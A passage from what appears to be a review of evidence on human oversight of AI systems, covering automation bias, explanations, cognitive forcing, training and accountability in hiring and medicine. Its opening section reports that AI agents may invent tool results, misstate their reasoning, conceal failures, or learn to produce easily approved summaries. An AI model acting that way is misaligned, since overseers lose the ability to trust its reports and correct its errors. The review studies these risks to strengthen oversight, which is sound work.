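AI agents make the practical problem worse and strengthen the sceptical argument. Suppose the retail chain replaces its CV tool with an agent that reads applications, looks up qualifications, writes to applicants and books interviews. If the agent takes 20 actions for each of 200 applicants a day, a recruiter who spends ten seconds checking each action needs about 11 hours to review a day's activity. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for activity that exceeds what humans can review. The problem grows with the number of agents and can exist long before any visible failure.

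The recruiter could approve only the most important actions, such as rejections. But if the agent misread a diploma ten steps earlier, it may still give a fluent and plausible justification for the rejection. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) gives several reasons why such mistakes are hard to see. Agents may invent tool results, give misleading accounts of their own reasoning or conceal failures. Experienced programmers also sometimes take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan.

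Repeated requests for approval can also cause what researchers call approval fatigue, in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues also point to the loss of practice that the World Economic Forum describes, and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They describe a possible feedback loop as well. If developers train an agent on approvals from tired users, it may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve without checking.

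Mitchell and colleagues recommend both technical and organisational measures, which supports the sociotechnical view. They say developers should make agents pause before consequential actions and limit what they may do without approval. Deployers should provide breaks, rotate staff, have people regularly do the work unaided, and remove targets that reward quick approval. Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools are necessary, but argue that no interface alone can fully solve the fatigue of long sessions. They add that breaks, rotation and planted errors keep working even when an overseer's judgement is failing, which favours organisational measures. However, theirs is a position paper, and some of its proposals are new and untested. They also acknowledge that monitoring overseers for fatigue could turn into workplace surveillance.

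AI agents also strengthen the case for putting automatic limits first, because a person can review only a small share of their actions, and hiring more reviewers is expensive and raises that share only slowly. Organisational measures can then protect the attention of the people who handle the remaining decisions. Gaube and colleagues say that systems with several interacting agents may be infeasible to oversee in real time and may need guardrails before deployment.

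Technical controls also have limits. As *Regulating AI Agents* explains, an emergency switch that shuts a system down after certain events works only if someone can specify those events in advance. Undoing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to. The chain can restore a deleted interview booking, but it cannot undo the effects of a rejection that led an applicant to take another job. Close oversight can also cost so much that there is no longer a reason to use an agent.

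There is some evidence that people adapt. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by the AI company Anthropic suggesting that experienced users let agents act without approval more often, but also interrupt them more often. These users may have moved from checking each step to watching for trouble, a sensible response to the volume. But interruption counts are as ambiguous as override rates.

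Green's demand for evidence before adoption would fill that gap. Before letting the agent send rejections, the chain could plant errors at different points in the agent's work and see how many the recruiters caught after several hours on the job. If the recruiters missed most of the errors, the chain could restrict the agent to reversible actions, such as booking interviews.

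## Evidence on explanations, warnings and interface design

Researchers have tested in many experiments whether a better interface helps people catch AI errors. Participants usually work through a series of cases with AI advice, some of it wrong, and the researchers compare two or more versions of the interface. Average accuracy is a poor measure of how well people catch errors, because if the AI is right most of the time, they can score higher by accepting more of its advice, including the wrong advice that an overseer is supposed to catch.

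In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. All had some experience of buying or judging used cars, but none was a professional dealer. Each participant saw the verdict of a language model that was correct for 75% of the cars. Some also saw a written explanation, the separate verdicts the model had reached from the photographs and from the technical data, or both.

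| | Verdict only | Verdict, separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Right decisions overall | 61.8% | 66.9% |

People with the fuller screen made more correct decisions but rejected wrong advice less often. The rarer the tool's errors, the less this failure affects average accuracy. If people behaved the same way with a tool that was wrong only 5% of the time, the fuller screen would raise their accuracy from about 67% to 75%, even though they would catch fewer errors.

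No group was as accurate as the AI alone, which was correct in 75% of cases. Across all versions of the screen, participants overrode 9.7 wrong verdicts and 20.8 correct ones in every 100 decisions, so they made about 11 more errors than the AI would have made alone.

Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, while rejection of wrong advice fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The separate verdicts raised acceptance of correct advice by a similar amount but cut rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. Participants seem to have taken agreement between the photographs and the data as proof that the AI was right, but Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that agreement was unrelated to whether the AI was right. In a real system, agreement might help people judge the advice, and the same display might then do less harm.

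### Explanations that fail to expose errors

Professionals can miss errors that an explanation points to. In a 2023 trial by Jabbour and colleagues, 457 clinicians in US hospitals diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from case descriptions and chest X-rays. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. An ordinary AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with image-based explanations. A deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. This difference was not statistically significant, though the results do not rule out a benefit from explanations of up to about 7 points.

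The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations explicitly showed biased models relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. An explanation can therefore reveal what went wrong without helping clinicians, perhaps because they don't recognise what they are seeing or don't look closely.

Later evidence also mostly indicates that explanations add little to the benefit of the advice itself. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. It reached 88.5% when they also saw a map of the image areas that had influenced the prediction, but this further gain was not significant. These averages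 don't show whether the map helped or hurt on the scans that the AI got wrong.

Language models can explain their advice in fluent prose, which might make errors easier to spot or just make the advice more convincing. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested this with 320 online participants. The participants used short profiles to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned above a certain income. They saw a prediction from GPT-4o, either alone or with a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

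Accuracy was similar in all four groups. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none. An exploratory analysis suggested that this did not improve accuracy because explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on correct ones. The extremely persuasive explanations slowed people down but did not raise reliance any further, perhaps because participants found them unconvincing.

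### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

A person who receives AI advice can accept it, check it or do the task alone. Accepting takes the least effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort they would save against the risk of a mistake. If reading an explanation takes about as much work as doing the task, people have little reason to check the advice. For example, someone verifying an AI's answer about a text may have to read the text anyway. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspect that this is why many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations.

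Five online studies with 731 people tested the idea using mazes. A simulated AI suggested one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route drawn on the maze, and the route went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. In small and medium mazes, the drawn route made no notable difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. It reduced the number of wrong exits they accepted in the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, where following a line until it hits a wall is much quicker than solving the maze.

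Vasconcelos and colleagues also found that explanations that took less effort to check did more to reduce acceptance of wrong answers. A written route ("left, up, right, up"), for example, contains the same information as a drawn one but takes more effort to check, because the reader has to trace it square by square.

This accounts for much of the disagreement between experiments. An explanation helps if it makes errors easier to verify. If it only makes the output sound better founded, people accept more advice, both right and wrong, as they did with the used cars.

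Suppose the retail chain's CV tool gives an applicant a low score because it has misread a foreign engineering degree as a school certificate. If it explained the score with a paragraph about "limited evidence of relevant education", the recruiter would have to reread the application to find the mistake, and the paragraph would sound just as reasonable if the applicant had no degree. The tool could instead show the line from the application next to the qualification it extracted. A recruiter who knew what the foreign title meant could then see the mismatch in seconds.

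The mazes were an unusually favourable case because a route through a wall is plainly wrong and the researchers made sure that the explanation always showed the mistake. A prediction that an applicant will be good with customers cannot be checked this way. Real explanations may also fail to reflect how the system reached its output. Placing an explanation directly on the material can reduce the effort of checking. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports that highlights within the question helped people judge whether the AI was right, but that misleading visual cues often persuaded people more than errors in text did.

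An explanation sometimes contains enough information for people to correct the advice it is meant to support. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, a 2025 study of people without medical training reading radiology reports, found cases in which the reader and the AI were both wrong, but the reader moved towards the right answer after seeing the explanation for the AI's prediction.

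### Step-by-step reasoning and lists of alternatives

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging recent result. The researchers gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI, and the others received GPT-4 output in one of three formats.

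| Format | First diagnosis correct | Radiologists followed it when right | Radiologists followed it when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short justifications | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges show how much the rates differed depending on whether the accompanying explanation was itself correct.

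Radiologists who saw an AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw an AI diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify errors. The results for the AI's wrong diagnoses give that conclusion less support, because radiologists who saw the reasoning followed 30% of them, about the same as those who saw a bare diagnosis. The 30% figure is based on only four cases, since the AI got 16 of the 20 right.

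Part of the gain may have come from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made its diagnoses slightly more accurate. The gain remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference in accuracy, but disappeared when the researchers compared only cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. However, this also excluded many of the cases where AI support could make a difference. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists.

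The results for ranked lists are more striking, because radiologists followed the first diagnosis in most of the cases where it was wrong. Listing possible diagnoses resembles good clinical practice and might be expected to keep doctors from fixing on one answer too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options can look like a complete set, so doctors stop thinking of others. A CV tool that lists five reasons for a rejection could have a similar effect on a recruiter, though the study did not test this.

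### Confidence displays and warnings

A confidence display is meant to direct attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong, but it cannot do this for errors the system makes confidently. In the earlier example, the CV tool made 20 of its 50 errors confidently, and a high score next to them would encourage recruiters to check them less.

Experiments have produced mixed results. Marusich and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which information about uncertainty led to better decisions than a prediction alone. They also cite a study by Steyvers and colleagues in which people who read language models' explanations overestimated how accurate the models were. That is a reason to show a reliable confidence figure alongside fluent text, because the text may be worded just as confidently when it is wrong.

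A general disclaimer, such as "AI can make mistakes", may make people more careful overall, but it does not tell them which output to check. According to Marusich and colleagues, Bo and colleagues tested a disclaimer that stayed on the screen and several alternatives in 2025, with people answering logic questions from a law school admission test. The disclaimer tended to improve how well people distinguished good advice from bad. The alternatives could reduce acceptance of wrong answers but also slowed decisions.

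People may also see a warning without knowing how to act on it. In the used-car experiment, some participants could see that the AI had reached opposite verdicts from the photographs and the technical data, but this did not change their decisions. However, *AI Knows Best?* reports other research in which people were more likely to question the AI when its visual and written explanations conflicted. Conflicting explanations may be easier to act on than conflicting verdicts alone.

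Mishra and colleagues propose showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict and telling users what a conflict means for the system's reliability. On the CV tool, a note might read, "The application form and the CV give different qualifications. In tests, scores for such applications were wrong one time in four." The recruiter would then know where to look and how much to doubt the score. The proposal itself still needs to be tested.

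### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing means designing an interface so that people have to think before they can accept AI advice. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" as examples from these fields.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing with AI advice in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary versions, its suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately, sometimes with a confidence figure. The three forcing versions made people click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their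 own answer first. The table covers only the task of finding the ingredient.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers on meals where the AI was wrong, but people still did much better on those meals when they never saw the AI's suggestion. Adding a confidence figure to the explanation made no significant difference.

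Average performance hardly changed, which implies that people did worse with forcing when the AI was right. Based on the averages, they found the right ingredient on roughly 72% of those meals with a simple explanation and 67% with forcing. That trade-off is worthwhile if missed errors are much more harmful than false overrides, but it might not be with a more accurate AI. If the same rates applied to a system that was wrong only 5% of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy from about 69% to 65%.

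Later studies make the benefit look less dependable. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant experiment on psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused. However, it summarises the research as showing that forcing reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions.

The failure was clearest among people with a low "need for cognition", the personality trait of enjoying effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues had seen a related pattern. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient and the best replacement) from 2% to 11% among people who scored high on the trait. The rise among low scorers, from 3% to 6%, could be due to chance. On the easier task of finding the ingredient, both groups improved by similar amounts. How well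 a forcing design works may therefore depend on whom the employer assigns to use it and how hard the decision is.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's is perhaps the most intuitive form of forcing, because it keeps the AI's answer from influencing theirs. In the meal experiment, its performance did not differ significantly from that of a 30-second wait or a button that revealed the advice.

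The timing of AI advice can also have side effects. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) studied people who wrote answers based on a source text, helped by an AI that sometimes made things up. In one version, people had to write their own answer before seeing the AI's, but this step did not offset the damage from the invented content. When the researchers later removed the step, people relied more on the AI, possibly because they had found writing first too tiring. An employer that drops such a step when the queue grows might see the same effect.

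A persuasive explanation can also mislead people who have already chosen an answer. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants chose an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and could then switch. With text explanations, people who had no experience of AI switched in 76.7% of the cases where the AI was right and they had been wrong, and in 73.3% of the cases where the AI was wrong. The explanations hardly helped them distinguish right suggestions from wrong ones. People with AI experience did somewhat better, switching in 51.1% and 36.9% of these cases respectively.

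Findings on when to show people an AI's recommendation appear to conflict. Buçinca and colleagues cite research in which people made better decisions if they saw the recommendation only after deciding alone. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnosis in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but helped little afterwards. These findings can both be true, because early advice probably helps most when the AI knows something the person would not think of, while late advice protects a good judgement the person would have made anyway. An employer whose overseers are there to catch errors has more reason to show the advice late.

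Answering first also uses up much of the time that the AI was supposed to save. The study of text writing therefore recommends such steps only where the AI does not show high confidence. The retail chain's recruiters could score those applications before seeing the tool's score, and see its score on the rest immediately. They would then be least protected against the tool's high-confidence errors.

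### What people like and what helps them

In the meal experiment, participants who preferred or trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, while those who found the task harder tended to do better on the same meals. The average differences between designs were small. On a five-point scale, participants rated their wish to use the system at 3.78 with simple explanations and 3.62 with forcing designs, a difference that could be due to chance. They found the forcing designs significantly more complex.

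The radiologists rated the three AI formats as about equally helpful, even though those who saw the ranked lists followed wrong diagnoses two to three times as often. In this case, popularity was unrelated to effectiveness rather than inversely related to it.

Studies of explanations often measure only how people react to them. Marusich and colleagues describe research in which general users found prose versions of technical explanations more convincing than the originals in at least 90% of cases. The medical imaging review includes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated heat-map explanations as easy to understand and trustworthy. Neither result shows whether people caught more errors, and the neurosurgeons did not benefit significantly from a similar kind of map.

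These findings matter for buyers because a demonstration of the CV tool will show recruiters how the interface feels but not which errors they miss. The chain could check this by planting errors in the demonstration. It would still have to take recruiters' dislike of a forcing step seriously, because recruiters who hate the step may write anything in the box to get past it, and the benefit measured in a short trial would then fade.

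### Averages across hundreds of experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, using standard deviations to compare studies that used different scales. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large difference. But they did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations. Explanations and confidence displays made no significant difference to either result.

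Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered more. When people were better, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, involving people lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone. One experiment used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people reached 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

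Comparing a human-AI team with the better of the two working alone is a demanding test. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of effective oversight: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and performing better together than either could alone. Overseers may fall short of the highest level and still prevent serious harm if the errors they catch are worse than the ones they add. The meta-analysis cannot show whether they do, because it pools overall performance and does not isolate the cases where the AI was wrong.

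The same researchers now run a self-updating version, in which AI agents find and code new studies. In October 2026, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reported results from 420 papers on generative AI. As before, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. This time, however, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone.

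That association is weak evidence that explanations help people catch errors. Average accuracy also rose in the used-car experiment, but because people accepted more good advice. The analysis of explanations was exploratory, and experiments that include explanations may differ from the rest in other ways. Still, the association means that the earlier finding of no effect should not be treated as settled for language models.

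### Sending only uncertain cases to a person

Researchers have done less work on systems that pass only their uncertain cases to a person. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three of the experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. In those three, the combination did slightly better on average than either people or AI alone, but the estimate was uncertain enough to be compatible with a sizeable loss.

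The 2026 update found that dividing work between people and AI was associated with better results than people achieved alone, and better results than whichever of the two did better alone. This finding is also exploratory, and it concerns division of labour in general. It would include, for example, AI drafting a letter and a person checking the facts, which has little to do with sending doubtful cases to an overseer.

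Sterz and colleagues describe a more specific method, conformal prediction. Instead of one answer, the system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, say 95%. If the set contains only one answer, the system acts on it without human input. Otherwise a person chooses. For example, the CV tool might narrow a foreign qualification to either a bachelor's or a master's degree and leave the recruiter to choose between them. They cite research that found that, for certain tasks, people made more accurate decisions when they could choose only from the set.

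The method looks similar to the ranked list that misled the radiologists, but that list had no guarantee of containing the right diagnosis. Even with a 95% guarantee, the right answer could be missing from up to one set in 20. A recruiter who may choose only from the set cannot correct those errors, which fits badly with the power to disregard or override an output under Article 14(4). The chain could let recruiters choose an answer from outside the set, but it would then lose some of the benefit of narrowing the choice.

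### From online volunteers to trained overseers

Many of these results come from people who judged cars, meals or mazes online for a small payment. Buçinca and colleagues excluded 49 of their 260 recruits for repeatedly choosing ingredients that were not on the plate. Trained overseers should be more attentive and know more about their work. *AutoAnalysis* found that online crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants. In the maze studies, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they could earn more for accuracy. A recruiter who cares about hiring well may therefore benefit more from a good explanation than an online participant would.

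Experts can still be misled, though. The biased model misled hospital clinicians, and radiologists followed most of the wrong diagnoses at the top of a list. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a mammogram study in which even very experienced radiologists became much less accurate when a supposed AI system gave them wrong suggestions. The evidence that professionals can be misled is therefore stronger than the evidence that any particular remedy helps them. Most of the evidence for cognitive forcing and for making AI output easier to check comes from volunteers.

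Working conditions may matter as much as the people. Mishra and colleagues made participants look at each car for at least 20 seconds, and Spitzer and colleagues set a minimum of 10 seconds per case with no upper limit. These minimum times removed some of the time pressure that overseers face and were themselves a mild form of forcing. In most of these experiments, the AI was wrong in about a fifth to a third of the cases. If errors are rarer in daily use, the prevalence effect could make detection rates lower than in any of the groups described here.

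The sessions were also short. Participants in the used-car study judged 16 cars in a median of 17 minutes, and those in the meal study answered 26 questions in about 15 minutes, so neither study could show whether, after several months, people still read explanations or think during a 30-second wait. In nearly all of these experiments, participants also had to decide every case themselves. Someone who only watches a system and steps in when something looks wrong has even less reason to examine an output that seems normal.

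## Evidence on training, accountability, incentives and second reviewers

To test an organisational measure, researchers would keep the AI and its screen the same and vary people's training, accountability or workload, or whether a colleague also checks. Few experiments do exactly this. Many compare people who already differ in experience, or train everyone and vary only the AI's advice, which limits what they can show about the measure.

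### Experienced overseers

An employer can choose overseers who know the work well. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 mammogram study in which Dratsch and colleagues measured how far experience protects radiologists from wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

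| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience mattered almost only when the AI's suggestion was wrong. If the AI were wrong 5% of the time, the most experienced group would rate about 80% of all mammograms correctly and the least experienced about 77%, so an employer that looked only at average accuracy would see little reason to pay for experience. But even the most experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms for which the AI's suggestion was wrong.

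*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study, is more favourable to experts. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without an AI system that sometimes marked a harmless structure as an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers called the scans that the AI marked falsely unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Nine readers are too few to show that experts are immune to the AI's errors.

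Reviewers can also judge a case correctly and still follow a wrong AI output. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation in which trainee radiologists received wrong AI estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases they still categorised correctly, they changed their plan for the patient to follow the AI. More practice in reading images would probably not have helped in these cases, because they had already read the image correctly. They may have needed the confidence, or the backing of a senior colleague, to act on their own reading.

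### Training

Training is the organisational measure the AI Act names most plainly, in Article 26(2). *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the doctors received the model's real recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

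| | Real recommendations | Errors in three of six |
|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the gap in reasoning scores averaged 14 percentage points over all six cases. If both groups scored equally on the three cases with unaltered advice, the errors in the advice lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points.

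The trial shows that doctors can make mistakes even after a substantial course, but not whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. Untrained doctors might have done just as badly or much worse. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), lists ChatGPT-4o as the intervention, and training was only a condition for taking part.

The design also makes it hard to say how much of the gap is automation bias, because the comparison group had good advice and no group worked without AI. A doctor who ignored a wrong recommendation and reasoned alone could still score lower than one who had a correct recommendation. Some of the 14 points may therefore reflect the lack of good advice rather than the effect of bad advice.

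Older research also casts doubt on training. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which affects experts as well as novices. Training could still be well worth having without preventing the bias, for example if it halved the number of wrong outputs people accept.

### Practising with failures

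The kind of training may matter more than the number of hours. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial plant with a system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced the system failing to raise an alarm, while the others only heard that failures might occur.

People who had experienced the failures relied less on the alarms and missed fewer problems that the machine had not flagged. But they followed wrong diagnoses as often as the others. Practice seems to have taught them about the particular failure they had met rather than given them a general habit of checking.

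If the same is true in hiring, a retail chain that shows its recruiters good applicants whom the CV tool left off the shortlist may get them to look beyond the shortlist. This is unlikely to make them better at spotting a wrong low score on an application they are reading. They would probably also need to practise with wrong scores. A slide telling recruiters that the tool can make mistakes resembles the weaker training in this experiment, though it might be enough to satisfy Article 14(4)(b).

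Overseers can keep practising after their training course ends. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes how airports insert fake threats into X-ray images of real bags so that screeners see weapons more often. Planted errors in an AI system's output could give overseers the same regular practice. It is an open question whether they would also reduce the acceptance of wrong advice, which the plant simulation did not achieve.

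### Accountability

Employers can also make people answer for how they use a system. Psychologists have found that this reduces many errors of judgement in other settings, so in the 1990s Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested it on airline pilots in *Automation Bias*. The pilots flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed or gave wrong information. Making some of them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who reported feeling accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, made fewer errors.

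*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* describes a similar pattern in two experiments, one with students and one with commercial pilots. In both, people who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to check whether it was right and made fewer errors.

These correlations are limited evidence for an employer, because conscientious people may both feel accountable and check their instruments. If so, a new reporting rule would change nothing. The experiment with pilots suggests this, since the researchers' attempt to create accountability did not work. But professional pilots may already feel so responsible for a flight that an experimenter's instruction adds little. Accountability measures could have more effect on recruiters who process hundreds of applications a day.

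What people are held accountable for probably matters too. The people who made fewer errors felt accountable for how they used the automation, not just for the result. If a retail chain asks its recruiters to justify only their overrides, they can avoid having to justify anything by accepting every score, as Sterz and colleagues feared. The chain could instead pick a few accepted and overridden scores at random each week and ask the recruiters how they checked them. None of these studies tested that arrangement, but it would at least not reward recruiters for accepting scores.

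### Professionals overseeing a discriminatory AI

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes one of the largest experiments on human oversight, run by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had done well.

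About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told those with AI advice which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how much each characteristic counted in the AI's advice.

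Despite the warning, professionals followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. Without AI, they had tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, and with the discriminatory AI it turned into a preference for men. The fair AI did not remove the bias by nationality.

No overseer followed the AI blindly. Even when it graded one applicant much higher than the other, overseers chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. They overrode it often, but their overrides did not single out the discriminatory advice.

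The European Commission (2025) summarised the experiment as evidence that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. That summary is fair for the kind of oversight tested, in which people got a warning and could choose freely. The researchers did not vary training, authority or the employer's instructions, so they did not test whether better-organised oversight would have worked better. The pay also rewarded picking productive applicants, and nothing rewarded fairness.

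In interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override, and for feedback on whether past decisions had been right. If such attitudes are common, an employer's norms could strengthen or weaken oversight. Recruiters might question unfair rankings more often if their manager praises them for it, and might not do so at all if the manager cares only about filling posts. But 13 volunteers describing their attitudes cannot show how much behaviour would change.

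### How closely people copy biased hiring advice

In an experiment from the University of Washington, people copied the AI much more closely. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the United States, recruited online, to screen applicants for 16 jobs. In each round they had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two of the four qualified applicants were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. All four were men with about equally good work histories. Since participants had to pick three people, they usually had to choose more from one group than the other.

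The table gives the results for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner or computer systems analyst.

| AI advice | How often the AI favoured white applicants | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately biased against them | 26% | 25% |
| Recommended only white applicants | 100% | 90% |
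| Recommended no white applicants | 0% | 9% |

People resisted the bias slightly when it was extreme and hardly at all when it was moderate. The moderate bias is the more realistic case, because Wilson and colleagues based it on the behaviour of real language models.

Neither experience in hiring or managing people nor knowledge of the use of AI in hiring helped to predict who would copy the AI. Even participants who called the AI's recommendations poor followed them to some extent. When the AI recommended no white applicants for high-status jobs, these participants were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white applicants than they were without AI. These analyses were exploratory, and few online participants will have had a professional recruiter's experience.

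The experiment also included an implicit association test, similar to those companies use in unconscious bias training. Some participants took the test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status, before they screened CVs. Taking it first shifted choices away from common stereotypes by up to 13%, but no single comparison between groups was statistically significant. The shift was also in participants' choices in general, so it does not show that the test made anyone resist biased advice.

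Differences between the tasks help explain why these participants copied the AI so much more closely than the European professionals did. The online participants chose between equally qualified applicants, so they could let the AI decide without picking a worse candidate. The professionals compared people who differed in education, income and interview score, and they had their own views on what mattered. Time pressure may also have contributed, since the online participants had about a minute for each qualified applicant.

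Because the candidates were equally qualified, the bias also appeared only in the totals, as in Laux and Ruschemeier's example of selection rates. More training in judging CVs would not reveal it, but the systemic layer of oversight that Gaube and colleagues recommend might.

### Do two people catch more than one?

Adding a second reviewer is a common safeguard. If each of two people independently notices 70% of errors, together they notice 91%, because they both miss only 9% (30% of 30%). The risk is social loafing, in which people put in less effort because someone else is doing the same job.

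Cymek tested this with a search task modelled on mammography. In the first experiment, 60 people looked for the letter E in 320 blurred images, one in ten of which contained it. Some worked alone. Others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair, and neither inspector saw what the other had marked. People who worked alone found 40% of the targets, and pairs found 71% between them. This was slightly more than the 64% expected from two people each working alone, so there was no sign of loafing. Over the whole session, a pair found about 11 more of the 36 targets than one person working alone, while false alarms rose only from 1.6 to 3.

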